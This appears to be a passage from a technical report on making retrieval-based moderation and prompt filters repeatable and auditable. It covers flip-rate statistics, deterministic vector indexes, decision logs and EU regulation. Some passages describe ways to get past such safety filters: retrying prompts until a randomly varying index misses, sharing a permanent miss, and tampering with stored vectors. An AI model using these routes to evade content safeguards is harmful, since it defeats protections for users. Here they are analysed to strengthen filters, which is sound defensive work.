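
Because most flips are likely to come from inputs near the decision threshold, a team can learn more from the same number of tests by choosing extra inputs there and then weighting the results to match real traffic. It sorts a large traffic sample into groups by the score that each input gets with exact search. If group $h$ makes up a share $w_h$ of traffic and has a flip rate $F_h$, the overall rate and its standard error are

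$$F=\sum_h w_hF_h,\qquad \text{SE}=\sqrt{\sum_h \frac{w_h^2s_h^2}{n_h}}$$

where $n_h$ is the number of tested inputs and $s_h$ the standard deviation of their individual flip rates. For a fixed total, the most precise design makes $n_h$ proportional to $w_hs_h$. The team has to define the groups before looking at the flips and draw inputs at random within each group.

A team measuring flip rates can't skip the clear cases, where the vote is very one-sided, because a graph search that gets stuck could flip even those. Clear cases also make up most of the traffic. If they account for 95% of inputs and the team finds no flips in 2,000 of them, the upper limit on their flip rate is 0.15%, so verdicts could still flip on up to 0.14% of all traffic.

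### From raw verdicts to an interval

In this invented example, a filter uses a language model to classify prompts, and close cases make up 5% of its traffic. The team tests 1,000 close inputs and 2,000 clear ones on ten index builds, each with a new seed and insertion order. It runs the classifier twice on each list of retrieved neighbors. For each input, the first run gives ten verdicts, one per build, and matching them with the second run's verdicts gives ten pairs, each from the same list.

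| Group | Split across ten builds | Repeat pairs that disagree | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 10–0 | 0 | 900 |
| Close | 7–3 | 0 | 60 |
| Close | 7–3 | 2 | 15 |
| Close | 9–1 | 2 | 15 |
| Close | 10–0 | 2 | 10 |
| Clear | 10–0 | 0 | 1,995 |
| Clear | 9–1 | 0 | 5 |

A 7–3 split has a pairwise flip rate of 21/45, and a 9–1 split has a rate of 9/45. The rate in the close group is therefore

$$\frac{75\times 21/45+15\times 9/45}{1{,}000}=3.8\%$$

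In the same group, 40 inputs each have two disagreeing repeat pairs out of ten, which makes the noise rate 0.8% and the excess 3.0%. The clear group has five 9–1 splits and no noise, so its excess is 0.05%. Weighting by traffic gives

$$0.05\times 3.0\%+0.95\times 0.05\%=0.20\%$$

Without the weights, the 3,000 inputs would give 1.03%, about five times too high.

To find the uncertainty from the choice of inputs, the team subtracts each input's noise rate from its flip rate and takes the standard deviation of the results. The standard deviation is 0.117 in the close group and 0.010 in the clear group. The formula above gives a standard error of 0.028 percentage points and a 95% interval of 0.14% to 0.25%. A simple random sample would have needed about 10,300 inputs to be this precise.

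That interval ignores differences between builds. Suppose the dissenting verdict on all five wavering inputs in the clear group came from build 7, while the flips in the close group were spread evenly over the builds. The team can check the effect of each build by leaving it out and recalculating. Without build 7 the estimate is 0.150%, and without any other build it is 0.203%. The jackknife, a simpler relative of the bootstrap, turns these ten estimates $F_{(b)}$ and their mean $\bar F$ into a standard error:

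$$\text{SE}_{\text{builds}}=\sqrt{\frac{9}{10}\sum_{b=1}^{10}\big(F_{(b)}-\bar F\big)^2}=0.048\text{ points}$$

The combined standard error, the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, is 0.055 points. The 95% interval becomes 0.09% to 0.31%, twice as wide as before. A bootstrap would show the influence of build 7 more fully, because about a third of its resamples would leave that build out. With only ten builds, either method gives a rough interval. The team should inspect build 7, since flips on clear inputs suggest that its searches sometimes end in the wrong region.

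### A short reporting template

Weng and colleagues recommend publishing a "Judge Card" with each safety judge, listing the model version, the audit date, the number of reruns and the rule for reading outputs. A report on index flips needs similar details. The example column uses the invented data and assumes that exact search always agrees with the majority of builds, that three quarters of the close group's flips go from block to allow, and that all five of the clear group's flips do.

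| Item to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Versions and date | Classifier, embedding model, library contents, search package, test date |
| Inputs | 1,000 close and 2,000 clear, weighted 5% and 95% |
| Conditions | New seed and insertion order for each of ten builds, two classifier runs per list |
| Flip rate against exact search | 0.14%, of which 0.11% block to allow and 0.03% allow to block |
| Flips by correctness | Not measured, because the inputs had no trusted labels |
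| Pairwise flip rate across builds | 0.24% |
| Inputs that wavered in ten builds | 0.69% |
| Flip rate among those | 35% |
| Disagreement on frozen lists | 0.04% |
| Excess flip rate | 0.20%, 95% interval 0.09% to 0.31% |
| Unreadable outputs | None |

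## Making the retrieval step repeatable

The simplest way to get the same neighbors every time is to compare each input with every stored entry. This exact search has no links or groups that a rebuild could change, and most of the moderation libraries described earlier are small enough for it. Operators of larger libraries can keep an approximate index and control how they build, copy and update it.

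### How large a library exact search can handle

Chen and colleagues' Class-RAG library has 7,050 entries. With DRAGON embeddings of 768 numbers, an exact search takes about 5.4 million multiplications (7,050 × 768). One processor core can do this in two or three milliseconds.

In *Operational Advice for Dense and Sparse Retrievers*, Lin (2024) timed exact search and HNSW on 29 text collections, using embeddings of the same size and 16 threads on a 2022 desktop computer. The table shows the times for six of the collections, excluding query embedding time.

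| Collection | Entries | Exact, queries per second | HNSW, queries per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 5,183 | 260 | 260 |
| FiQA | 57,638 | 290 | 330 |
| Quora | 522,931 | 75 | 200 |
| NQ | 2.7 million | 15 | 140 |
| FEVER | 5.4 million | 7.3 | 63 |
| BioASQ | 14.9 million | 2.6 | 56 |

Below 100,000 entries the difference is negligible, probably because fixed overhead takes most of the time. In the last four rows, the number of entries multiplied by the exact search rate is always about 40 million. For a machine like Lin's, this gives a rough limit:

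$$\text{largest library}\approx\frac{40\text{ million}}{\text{queries per second}}$$

At Bluesky's average of 43 posts a second, one such machine could run exact search over about 930,000 entries, or fewer if it also had to handle peaks in traffic. Exact search over ten million entries would take about 11 machines, but HNSW would probably need only one. Lin's HNSW searches kept 1,000 candidates, far more than most filters need, so a typical filter would gain more speed from HNSW than the table shows.

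The delay for each user matters too. If each of Lin's threads handled one query at a time, a thread compared about 2.5 million entries a second. At that rate, one thread could search 125,000 entries in 50 milliseconds, and 16 threads sharing one query could search about two million. Exact search is therefore a sensible default up to roughly 100,000 entries and often practical up to a million. Beyond a few million, it needs more hardware, or users must accept slow answers.

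For exact search over millions of vectors, the vectors need to be in memory to avoid long delays. *Filtered Vector Search in a Disaggregated Lakehouse* (2026) reports that exact search over 11.5 million vectors took one to two seconds when they were already in memory and about 21 seconds when they were not. An IVF index took 0.67 seconds.

Compressed codes can speed up a full scan. Loh and Lee scanned one-bit codes for every vector and computed exact distances only for the vectors they could not rule out from the codes. This was 12 to 20 times as fast as FAISS's exhaustive search and kept the chance of missing neighbors within a chosen limit. *Exact and Deterministic Patch Descriptor Retrieval via Hierarchical Normalization* instead trains image descriptors so that exact search over them takes little compute, but this doesn't help an operator who has already chosen a text embedding model.

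A search package's "brute-force" mode can be inexact if it scans only compressed vectors. *MonaVec* (2026) describes a package for small devices with this kind of brute-force mode. Its recall@10 on text embeddings was between 0.85 and 0.96, even though the search scanned every compressed vector.

Another advantage of exact search for moderation is that new examples don't have to be inserted into a graph. Lin took 10 minutes to prepare the BioASQ collection for exact search and 76 minutes for HNSW.

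### Measures for larger libraries

An operator who needs an approximate index can combine several measures, because each one removes a different source of variation.

| Measure | What it removes | What can still vary | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One index file for every replica | Differences between replicas' graphs | The next rebuild, rounding on other processors | Copying the file after each update |
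| Fixed seed, order and thread count | Most differences between rebuilds; one thread also removes timing effects | Other software or hardware | Slower builds on one thread |
| Deterministic parallel construction | Effects of thread timing | Other software or hardware | Possibly a change of package |
| Extra candidates and exact rescoring | Errors from compressed distances, some misses | Neighbors the search never reached | More distance calculations, storage for full vectors |
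| Ties broken by a stable identifier | Arbitrary order among equal distances | Order among near-ties | Almost none |
| Removal of duplicates | Most exact ties, conflicting labels on one text | Near-duplicates | Staff time to settle the labels |
| Pinned model, software and number format | Unplanned changes from upgrades | Batch effects, new hardware | Delayed upgrades |
| Numbered library releases | Unplanned changes between releases | The intended changes | Slower updates, storage for old releases |

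### Copying one index to every replica

The operator builds the index on one machine, tests it and copies the finished file to the others. A checksum, a short code computed from every byte of the file, shows whether a copy is identical. Martinico and colleagues measured about 3.4 kilobytes of memory per entry for hnswlib with 768-number embeddings. At that rate, an index of 40,000 cases would take roughly 140 MB, which is a manageable size to copy.

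A search over identical files can still return different results if the software reads vectors from disk during the search. *RaBitQ-SSD* (2026) tested this by running 10,000 queries eight times each. The search discards a candidate if its estimated distance is greater than that of the best candidates found so far. The disk can deliver candidates in a different order each time, so a slightly wrong estimate may eliminate a true neighbor in one run but not in another. A version that schedules the exact distance calculations returned different top-ten lists for only 5 of the 10,000 queries. Another version varied more, with recall@100 between 0.9005 and 0.9069 across the eight runs. Keeping the whole index in memory avoids the problem.

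### Rebuilding the same index

An operator who has lost the index file, or an auditor who wants to check that it came from the stated library, needs to be able to build the same index again, because copying the file doesn't help in either case. The table shows how many of the 33 queries in Suzuki's rebuild tests returned the same six passages in the same order as with the first index. The hnswlib search list held ten candidates.

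| Change from the first build | hnswlib | Elasticsearch |
|---|---|---|
| None (same order, one thread or writer) | 33 of 33 | 30 of 33 |
| Reverse order | 5 | 26 |
| Parallel insertion | 24–29 | 27–30 |
| One document added, then deleted | 33 | 30 |
| The same, followed by a forced merge | Not tested | 17 |
| Three shards instead of one | Not tested | 27 |

For hnswlib, a fixed order and one thread were enough, but Elasticsearch's users would do better to copy the index than to rebuild it.

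Using the order of the library file can lower recall if similar entries are grouped together, but other fixed orders are possible. Shuffling the entries with a recorded seed works until someone adds an entry, which can rearrange the whole list. Sorting them by a hash of their permanent identifiers is better because the order looks random and existing entries keep their relative positions when new ones are added.

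Building the index on one thread is practical for most moderation libraries. Lin's builds for collections under 100,000 entries mostly took well under a minute on 16 threads, so building on one thread would probably take at most 15 minutes.

### Deterministic construction with many threads

Larger indexes have to be built in parallel, and the locks usually used for this let thread timing affect which vectors are linked. *ParlayANN* (Manohar, Dhulipala and colleagues, 2023) removes the locks by inserting vectors in batches.

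For every new vector in a batch, the software searches the same frozen copy of the graph and selects links from the results. The order in which threads finish doesn't affect these links because no thread changes the graph during this step. The software then collects all the links that point back to existing nodes and groups them by node. If a node has too many, the software selects which to keep from the full set. The batches start small and double in size, up to 2% of the collection, so that early vectors don't miss too many potential neighbors.

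This sacrifices little quality or speed. Manohar and colleagues tested the method with DiskANN on a million image descriptors, and at equal recall, search speed was within 1% of the speed with an index built one vector at a time. On a 48-core machine, their HNSW version built its index about 1.4 times as fast as the original software, whose locks slowed it down.

Martinico and colleagues adapted the method for their package, kANNolo. They limit most batches to 0.5% of the vectors already inserted, because larger batches lowered recall, by up to 0.15 percentage points when the limit was 2%. They also sort the returning links, so the order in which threads finish can't affect which links the software keeps. On the DRAGON text collection, kANNolo took 1,710 seconds to build an index and hnswlib took 1,726 with a shuffled order. The files are guaranteed to be byte-identical only across builds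 for the same type of processor, since another type may round distances differently.

### Rescoring, ties and duplicates

Fetching more candidates than the filter needs and then computing their exact distances makes the final list less dependent on the graph. Two graphs give the same result whenever both sets of candidates include all the true neighbors. In Suzuki's tests, a search list of 100 was enough for every hnswlib build to match exact search.

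Rescoring can even save time, because the first search can use small compressed vectors. At 99% accuracy, Martinico and colleagues' two-stage index was half the size of hnswlib's and answered 2.5 to 3.3 times as many queries per second. But Loh and Lee point out that rescoring an HNSW result cannot find missed neighbors, because the search never visited those vectors.

After rescoring, the filter should sort by distance and break ties by a permanent identifier, such as a case number. Suzuki's system breaks ties by document identifier, then by the passage's position in the document. An internal row number won't work if it changes during a merge. The sorting must happen before the software cuts the list to its final length, because if the 16th and 17th entries tie and the database returns only 16, sorting afterward can't recover the one it left out.

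Rounding errors can make two equal distances come out different, and then the identifier no longer decides their order. Rounding all distances to, say, five decimal places removes many of these differences, but not all. Two computations may give 0.1234549 and 0.1234551 for the same distance, and these round to 0.12345 and 0.12346.

Many ties disappear if the operator removes duplicates. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis found pairs of texts that were identical except for capitalization and extra spaces, although the collection marked only one of each pair as relevant. A moderation team could normalize its texts to remove these differences, merge exact copies and have someone settle any conflicting labels. It should keep real variants of a jailbreak, because each gives the search another chance to find a match. The team should also test the filter again after merging, because a text stored five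 times could previously count as five votes.

### Pinning versions and testing the settings

The live filter should use the same embedding model, package versions and number format as the system the operator tested. The type of GPU matters too. When Suzuki replaced one GPU model with another, the embeddings of all 337 documents changed slightly, but two machines with the new GPU model produced identical results. Storing the library's embeddings, instead of recomputing them on each machine, limits this problem to incoming prompts.

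Settings with names like "deterministic" also need testing. In embedding tests by Wang, Tallent and colleagues, PyTorch's determinism settings changed no vectors, but the models typically ran 10% to 15% faster with the settings off.

Embeddings can still vary on a busy server. Suzuki embedded documents with vLLM, first in a single run and then in two simultaneous runs, without the batch-invariant routines described earlier. The vectors changed for at least 332 of the 337 documents. A separate server that embedded one text at a time gave identical vectors even with two simultaneous runs. A useful test is therefore to embed the same inputs on an idle server and on a busy one, with each setting on and off, and compare the checksums.

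### Releasing the library in numbered versions

If moderators edit a live index throughout the day, two inputs submitted an hour apart may be checked against different versions of the library. With numbered releases, the operator collects the edits, builds and tests a new index, and switches every replica to it. The filter can then record the release number with each verdict, which is useful for the decision logs discussed in the next section.

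Feretzakis and Papaspyridis use a strict form of this for devices without an internet connection. Each update lists its additions, replacements and deletions, and identifies the version it follows. Changing an existing entry requires signatures from several editors, and the device blocks rollbacks to older versions. These checks blocked all 12 improper updates that targeted a package's structure or history. A signature proves who published an update but not that the vectors match their texts, so the receiver has to recompute some of the vectors to check.

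Releases delay new examples, which is a problem when a jailbreak is spreading. Until the next release, the filter can keep urgent additions in a small separate list and run an exact search on it alongside the main index search. Loh and Lee's index similarly holds new vectors in a separate segment and marks deletions without changing the rest. The small list needs version numbers too.

The operator should undo a bad release by restoring the old file instead of reversing the edits. After Suzuki added a document to Elasticsearch, deleted it and forced a merge, only 17 of 33 queries returned their original results, even though the index again held the original documents. In Suzuki's own system, which uses exact search, deleting the added document restored the database byte for byte.

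### Fixed-point and integer arithmetic

Unlike these measures, integer arithmetic can guarantee identical distances on different types of processor, because adding integers in any order gives the same total as long as the total fits in the available space. *Valori* (Gudur, 2025) describes a vector store that converts each coordinate to a whole number of steps of 1/65,536, then builds the index and computes all distances with integers.

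Gudur inserted 10,000 vectors on an x86 machine, copied the stored state to an ARM machine and found that the checksums matched and the integer search returned results in the same order. Because the ARM machine received a copy, the test doesn't show that the two machines would build the same index independently. Valori inserts each batch in a fixed order, usually by identifier, which should make independent builds match. That order could lower recall, though, if neighboring identifiers belong to similar cases.

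On MiniLM embeddings, Valori's top ten results overlapped by 99.8% with those of a floating-point index built the same way, a difference of one neighbor for every 50 queries. Searches took less than half a millisecond on a laptop, but Gudur expects integer arithmetic in software to be slower than floating-point arithmetic in hardware. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent evaluation.

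Valori doesn't make the embedding model repeatable, and converting its output to integers doesn't fully hide the differences. Gudur printed five coordinates of one sentence's embedding from an x86 machine and an ARM machine. They differ by about 0.00000006 on average. A difference that small changes the converted integer only if the two values fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, which happens with probability

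$$\frac{0.00000006}{0.000015}\approx 0.4\%$$

A MiniLM vector has 384 coordinates, so on average one or two of them would change. If those five coordinates are typical, only about a quarter of the vectors would be identical on both machines. The effect on the neighbors would be tiny, but the checksums would differ.

Coarser quantization removes more of the rounding differences. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis compared codes computed on a GPU and a CPU. With 8 bits per coordinate, about 99% of MiniLM vectors and 91% of BGE-M3 vectors had identical codes on both. With one bit, both figures were above 99.9%. But one-bit codes make distances so imprecise that the search needs rescoring with the full vectors, which reintroduces their rounding differences.

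Running the embedding model in integers would close this gap. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) reports that a language model produced the same output checksum on ARM and x86 processors. An image model using the same arithmetic selected the same region of a picture as its floating-point version, although the scores differed by up to 0.049. The published speed comparisons use the system's own slow version as the baseline, so its speed relative to ordinary inference is unclear. Integers alone are not enough, since 8-bit models that recompute their scale for every batch are among the least repeatable.

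For most filters, it is easier to embed the library once, copy the vectors and run live queries on one type of processor. Fixed-point search makes more sense when several organizations have to reproduce each other's results on different hardware.

### A repeatable index can repeat the same mistake

A deterministic index build repeats the same errors every time. Suppose the builder starts the five-vector graph with A and then inserts B and D in one batch. It links both to A but not to each other, because neither is in the graph yet when it chooses the other's links. C also links to A, but A can keep only two links, so the builder drops A's link to C because B and D are closer. The search then returns A, B and D on every build, and the majority vote always allows a prompt that it would block with exact search.

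Suzuki's figures suggest this happens in practice. With a fixed order and one thread, hnswlib repeated its results for all 33 queries, but reversing the order changed 28 of them. hnswlib ranks these vectors by their full distances, so two different lists can't both be right unless entries tie. For nearly all of those 28 queries, at least one of the two indexes must have missed a true neighbor. Accuracy can be far worse even when a system repeats its results exactly. MonaVec returns the same results every time on a given build, but its recall on raw image pixels was only 0.62.

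If a fixed index misses an example, the miss is permanent, and attackers can find it once and share it. But a fixed index does prevent them from getting a different result by repeating the same prompt, which random misses would allow. If every attempt met a new index with a 5% chance of missing the matching example, a sender would have a 64% chance of at least one miss in 20 attempts.

The operator can find permanent misses by regularly comparing the index with exact search, even if exact search is too slow for live traffic. Before each release, the operator runs a new sample of recent inputs through both and compares the neighbor lists and verdicts. At the speed of Lin's machine, 3,000 exact searches of a million entries take about 75 seconds. The same number of searches takes 50 to 100 minutes in a library of 11.5 million entries, at one to two seconds each. If none of the 3,000 verdicts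 differs, the true flip rate against exact search is probably below 0.1%.

When the comparison finds a miss, the team can lengthen the search list or rebuild the index with another seed, then run the comparison again. Because the index is repeatable, the team can reproduce the miss while looking for its cause and know that the corrected index will behave the same on every replica. Inputs that failed should stay in the test set for later releases, alongside the new sample.

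Choosing a new seed for every release keeps a miss from lasting for years, and recording the seed lets an auditor rebuild any past index. But a new seed may also change verdicts unrelated to the edits, so it is better to keep the old one while the comparison finds no important misses.

Exact search is the right standard for judging the index, but not the whole filter. If the nearest stored example has the wrong label, the filter will make the same mistake whether exact or approximate search retrieves it. Finding those errors requires inputs that people have labeled independently.

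## Recording decisions so that they can be replayed and audited

When a user disputes a blocked post, the operator can run the filter on it again, but the result may reveal little about the original decision because the library may have new entries or the index may have a new graph. A different verdict would not show that the first one was wrong, and the same verdict might rest on different examples. A log of the original decision gives the operator more reliable evidence.

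### Three levels of replay

The strictest replay reproduces every number to the last bit, from the embedding to the final score. It needs the same input, model, index file, software and type of processor, and often the same batch of other inputs. Few live services could meet all these conditions for a decision made months ago.

A less strict replay returns the same neighbor list, but the distances may differ slightly. To run it, the operator needs the query vector and either a copy of the index file or, if the original search was exact, the library's vectors.

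The easiest way to replay a decision is to skip the search and apply the decision rule to the logged neighbors. The auditor then checks that the result matches the recorded verdict. This works even if the index no longer exists.

For a vote, this last check is arithmetic. For a filter like Class-RAG, the auditor has to run the language model again on the logged examples, and the model may change its verdict. The log should therefore include the model's score. If the threshold is 0.5 and the score moves from 0.503 to 0.498, the verdict flips, but the change is small enough to be rounding noise, whereas a fall from 0.9 to 0.2 needs another explanation. If a cloud provider has retired the model, the auditor can only compare the logged score with the threshold.

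### A sample log entry

This invented entry records the five-vector example, with the approximate search that missed C. A digest is a checksum of the data.

| Field | Logged value | Use in an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Post 7731, digest 9c41… | Finding the post and detecting later edits |
| Query vector | Encrypted copy, digest e07b… | Searching again without a new embedding |
| Embedding model | Version 3, FP32 | Recomputing the vector |
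| Library | Release 112 | Finding the entries and labels then in use |
| Index | File digest 5d2a…, package version, search list of 3 | Repeating the search |
| Neighbors, with cosine distances | A, harmful, 0.01519; B, safe, 0.06031; D, safe, 0.23396 | Checking the evidence |
| Rule and threshold | Three votes, block at two harmful | Recalculating the verdict |
| Classifier | None | Identifying the model, if there is one |
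| Verdict | Allow, December 2, 2026, 14:07 UTC | Comparing with the replay |

The auditor counts one harmful vote. The rule requires two to block, so the verdict not to block follows from the list. It would still follow from the list even if every later build of the index returned A, B and C.

The replay doesn't show that the list was complete, so the auditor runs an exact search over release 112 with the saved query vector. This search finds C at a distance of 0.09369, closer than D, and the vote becomes two to one for blocking. The log lets the auditor check the filter's rule and the search separately, which a simple rerun would not. The filter applied its rule correctly, but the original search didn't find the right evidence.

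A replay can give the wrong result if the log leaves out small details. Under kNNGuard's distance weighting, the three neighbors give a score of 0.76. If the log rounded their distances to two decimal places, the recalculated score would be 0.70, and a block by a filter with a threshold of 0.75 would look like an error. The log must also include the labels as they stood at the time, since moderators may change them later. In a system like CaseLaw, it must include the written description of the post, which a second run may word differently. The logged neighbors must come from the search that produced the verdict, not a second search made for the log.

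### Whether any flip rate above zero ruins an audit trail

Atkinson (2026), in *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI*, argues that random sampling makes audit trails unreliable in systems that advise universities on which students need help, and that staff can no longer explain why the system made a recommendation on a particular day. If a language model samples its output at random, two identical student records have a nonzero chance of getting different recommendations. Atkinson, who works at the company Verificate, designed the proposed alternative, a small trained model that always picks its highest-scoring action. Identical records therefore always get the same recommendation, which is a flip rate of 0%.

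The sample entry is a counterexample to the stronger part of this claim. It shows why the filter allowed post 7731 on December 2, even if the filter would treat the same post differently today. An audit trail can accurately record past decisions that nobody can repeat.

Atkinson's guarantee also covers only the last step, where the model gives the same action whenever it receives the same 12 numbers describing a student. In the full design, a language model would first extract those numbers from free text, but the study took them directly from a structured dataset. A 0% flip rate at the last step is therefore equivalent to replaying a verdict from a logged neighbor list. A plain vote over the same list also gives the same verdict every time, but this doesn't stop the list from changing.

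Atkinson is right that unrepeatable decisions make a rerun weaker evidence. If a deterministic system gives a new answer, something must have changed, perhaps because someone altered the log. One mismatch proves little when the system is nondeterministic, but an operator who has measured the flip rate can still test a large sample. If 0.2% of reruns normally differ, an auditor who reruns 1,000 randomly chosen decisions should expect about two mismatches. Ten or more would occur by chance only about once in 20,000 audits. Such a test can reveal a general problem, but the auditor needs the log to settle a single disputed verdict.

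### Storage and privacy

An entry with 16 neighbors takes roughly 500 bytes without the query vector, and a vector of 1,024 numbers adds about 4 kilobytes. At Bluesky's average of 43 posts a second, six months of entries would take about 0.3 terabytes without vectors and 3.1 terabytes with them. A large platform can easily store either amount. Old library releases take even less space. For a library of 40,000 cases, the vectors from a year of weekly releases take about 8.5 gigabytes.

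Privacy is the harder problem. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis note that earlier researchers have largely reconstructed texts from their embeddings. An operator who deletes a private message but keeps its vector may therefore still have much of the message. The operator should protect the vector as carefully as the text, with encryption, restricted access and a deletion date.

A digest reveals less but is also less useful. An auditor can use it to confirm that a saved vector is the original, but not to run a search. The auditor also can't reliably reproduce the digest by embedding the text again, because one changed bit in the vector gives a completely different digest. If the text is short, someone could identify it by computing the digests of likely messages and looking for a match, so the operator should use a keyed digest, which requires a secret key to compute.

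Even the neighbor list can be sensitive. If all 16 neighbors are examples about self-harm, the log reveals what the user wrote about.

One compromise is to keep the short entry for every decision and the full vector only for blocked inputs, close votes and a random sample of the rest. The random sample is needed because search errors make a threshold filter allow harmful inputs, and people rarely complain when that happens. After the operator deletes the text and vector, an auditor can still check whether the verdict follows from the logged neighbors, but not whether the search missed any.

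### Checking that stored vectors match their texts

The log identifies library entries by number, and an auditor who looks them up will read their texts, but the search used their vectors. Someone with access to the publishing system could leave every text unchanged and move the vector of a harmful example far from the prompts it should match. The library would look complete to the auditor, but the filter would not find that example.

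A digital signature doesn't prevent this, because the signature is still valid if the signer chose the false vectors or an attacker altered the vectors before they were signed.

One way to check a stored vector is to embed its text again and accept the stored vector if it is close enough to the new one. Some tolerance seems necessary because of rounding, but an attacker can exploit that tolerance. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis calculated that, for Wikipedia questions, a tolerance of 2.6° would let an attacker put the wrong passage first for 17% to 25% of the queries that originally found the right one. Compressed vectors need more tolerance, because compression changes them. The share of queries exposed to the attack was 2% to 15% with 8 bits per coordinate, 55% to 89% with 4 bits, and 100% with 1 bit.

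They also attacked a FAISS index of 57,638 financial texts. The index used product quantization, which divides each vector into pieces and replaces each piece with the number of the closest pattern in a codebook. All 60 altered vectors passed the tolerance check, and the attacker's document came first for 25% of the targeted queries.

Their alternative, code-level verification, compares the compressed codes instead of the approximate vectors:

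1. The auditor embeds the text with the agreed model.
2. The auditor compresses the result with a codebook from a trusted source.
3. The stored code must match the auditor's code at every position. The only exception is a position where the auditor's own value lies so close to a boundary between two codes that rounding could have changed it. There, the neighboring code is also acceptable.
4. The auditor replaces the accepted codes with the recomputed ones, so a publisher gains nothing by choosing between two acceptable codes.

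Suppose the boundary between codes 4 and 5 is 0.045, and rounding can shift a value by up to 0.0000003. An auditor who computes 0.0449999 accepts either code, but one who computes 0.043 accepts only code 4.

The tests used boundary zones of about this width for MiniLM and ten times wider for BGE-M3. The method accepted every honest vector on a desktop, an Apple laptop and a Raspberry Pi. It detected all 60 altered vectors in the FAISS attack. An auditor could replace all the codes without comparing them, but then nobody would learn that someone had tampered with the library.

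Computing the embeddings takes most of the time. The Apple laptop's processor embedded the 57,638 texts with MiniLM in 277 seconds. BGE-M3 took 966 seconds for 5,000 texts, which suggests about two hours for a library of 40,000 similar texts.

The method doesn't check the links in an HNSW graph, because the texts alone don't determine them. A missing link could make an entry unreachable even if every vector is correct. The auditor still has to compare the index with exact search and check the labels separately.

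### Logging and consistency under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, in enough detail to trace how they work (European Commission, *Article 12*). Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects.

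Neither rule applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the high-risk requirements to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, education and critical infrastructure, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

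Most filters described here fall outside these rules, because Annex III does not list general chatbots or the moderation of social media posts. A filter may be covered if it is part of a larger high-risk system, such as a recruitment tool. It could also count as a safety component if it is meant to prevent health risks, for example by blocking dangerous advice from a medical device that needs outside certification.

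The Act specifies what logs must contain for remote biometric identification, such as searching for a face in a database. According to the text reproduced by DATUREX, the log must include the times of use, the reference database, the inputs that led to a match and the people who verified the results. This resembles a log for a retrieval-grounded filter, but it doesn't have to include inputs that found no match, even though these include any whose match an approximate search missed.

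According to springlex's *Article 19 Automatically generated logs*, providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months unless other laws, particularly data protection laws, provide otherwise.

A separate rule in the 2026 regulation took effect on December 2, 2026 and covers systems that aren't high-risk. It bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. If such output is foreseeable and reproducible, the provider needs reasonable safeguards against it. According to the regulation's introductory text, these safeguards can include prompt guardrails and content filters, and should "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the risk. A provider of an image generator could use flip-rate tests and logs as part of the evidence that its safeguards do this.

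### Reasons and appeals under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (*Regulation (EU) 2022/2065*, 2022), which EUR-Lex lists as in force, matters more for social media. The adopted text from the Council of the European Union requires a hosting service to give users a statement of reasons when it removes or demotes content for breaking the law or the service's terms. The statement must describe the facts behind the decision, the rule applied, any use of automation and the ways to appeal. Exceptions include deceptive high-volume advertising.

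Online platforms must also accept complaints for at least six months. They must handle complaints in a "non-arbitrary manner" and can't decide them by automated means alone. A platform that answered a complaint only by running the filter again would break the rule, even if the filter were repeatable. Small companies are generally exempt from the complaint rules but not from giving reasons. Providers of very large platforms must pay for an independent audit at least once a year and give the auditors access to relevant data.

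These duties cover some search errors less well than others. When a missed neighbor causes the filter to allow a harmful post, there is no restriction to explain, and the decision is reviewed only if someone reports the post or an auditor samples it.

| Filter | AI Act logging rules | Digital Services Act reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt filter on a general chatbot | Outside | Usually outside, since it doesn't restrict hosted content |
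| Moderation of posts on a social network | Normally outside | Covered |
| Filter inside a recruitment tool | Covered as part of the tool from December 2027 | Usually outside |
| Filter on an image generator | Normally outside, but the ban on abusive images applies | Usually outside |

Neither law requires identical outputs for identical inputs. Article 15 concerns the system's level of performance, so a filter that misses 1% of harmful inputs every month may comply even if it misses different inputs each time. The Digital Services Act comes closer by requiring "non-arbitrary" decisions, including those on reported content. A platform would find it hard to defend removing a post if an identical post stayed up only because another server had a different graph. Platforms must also publish indicators of their automated tools' accuracy and possible error rate, but the Act doesn't mention a flip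 rate.

### Whether variation is itself a wrong

Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, argue that it is. They trained a classifier for toxic text 40 times, changing only the random seed, and kept the 35 versions that performed about as well as an established model. For roughly 30% of the test statements, at least two versions disagreed. Human annotators had agreed unanimously on some of these statements.

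They compare such a classifier to a judge who sometimes decides cases by flipping a coin. On this view, the procedure is unjust even when the verdict is correct, because the coin doesn't follow a rule, the person affected can't see that the judge used one, and some groups face more coin flips than others. In one dataset, verdicts conflicted for 38% of statements about race, compared with 20% of misogynistic or misandrist statements.

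The 30% figure is weak evidence of how often an index rebuild changes a verdict, because retraining changes the whole classifier and researchers had designed several of the test sets to be difficult. The figure is also a waver fraction, so it includes statements on which only one of the 35 versions gave a different verdict. But the moral argument still applies if a post stays up or comes down because of thread timing, which affects the index's links but has nothing to do with the post.

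The opposing argument comes from hiring and lending. An employer who uses a poor test may reject good candidates, but employers don't generally owe applicants an efficient selection process. On this view, a single arbitrary rejection wrongs nobody unless it breaks a promise or involves something like discrimination. Serious harm begins when many employers use the same test, because they then all reject the same people. Errors that every employer shares can therefore be worse than errors that vary between employers, and some randomness may help.

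Suppose ten platforms each wrongly block 1% of harmless posts. If they share one filter and one index, 10,000 posts in every million are blocked on all ten. If their errors are independent, almost no post is blocked everywhere, but about 9.6% are blocked on at least one platform. Independent errors reduce safety when filters miss harmful prompts, because if ten chatbots each miss 1% of them independently, about 9.6% will succeed on at least one chatbot.

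This is a good argument for platforms to have different libraries and filters, but a much weaker defense of one platform giving two verdicts on the same post. Platforms publish rules and users rely on them, so the exception for broken promises applies. Each platform can also make its own verdicts repeatable without copying another platform's. When a post's verdict changes from build to build, the operator can use exact search or a human reviewer to decide the case on the post's content.
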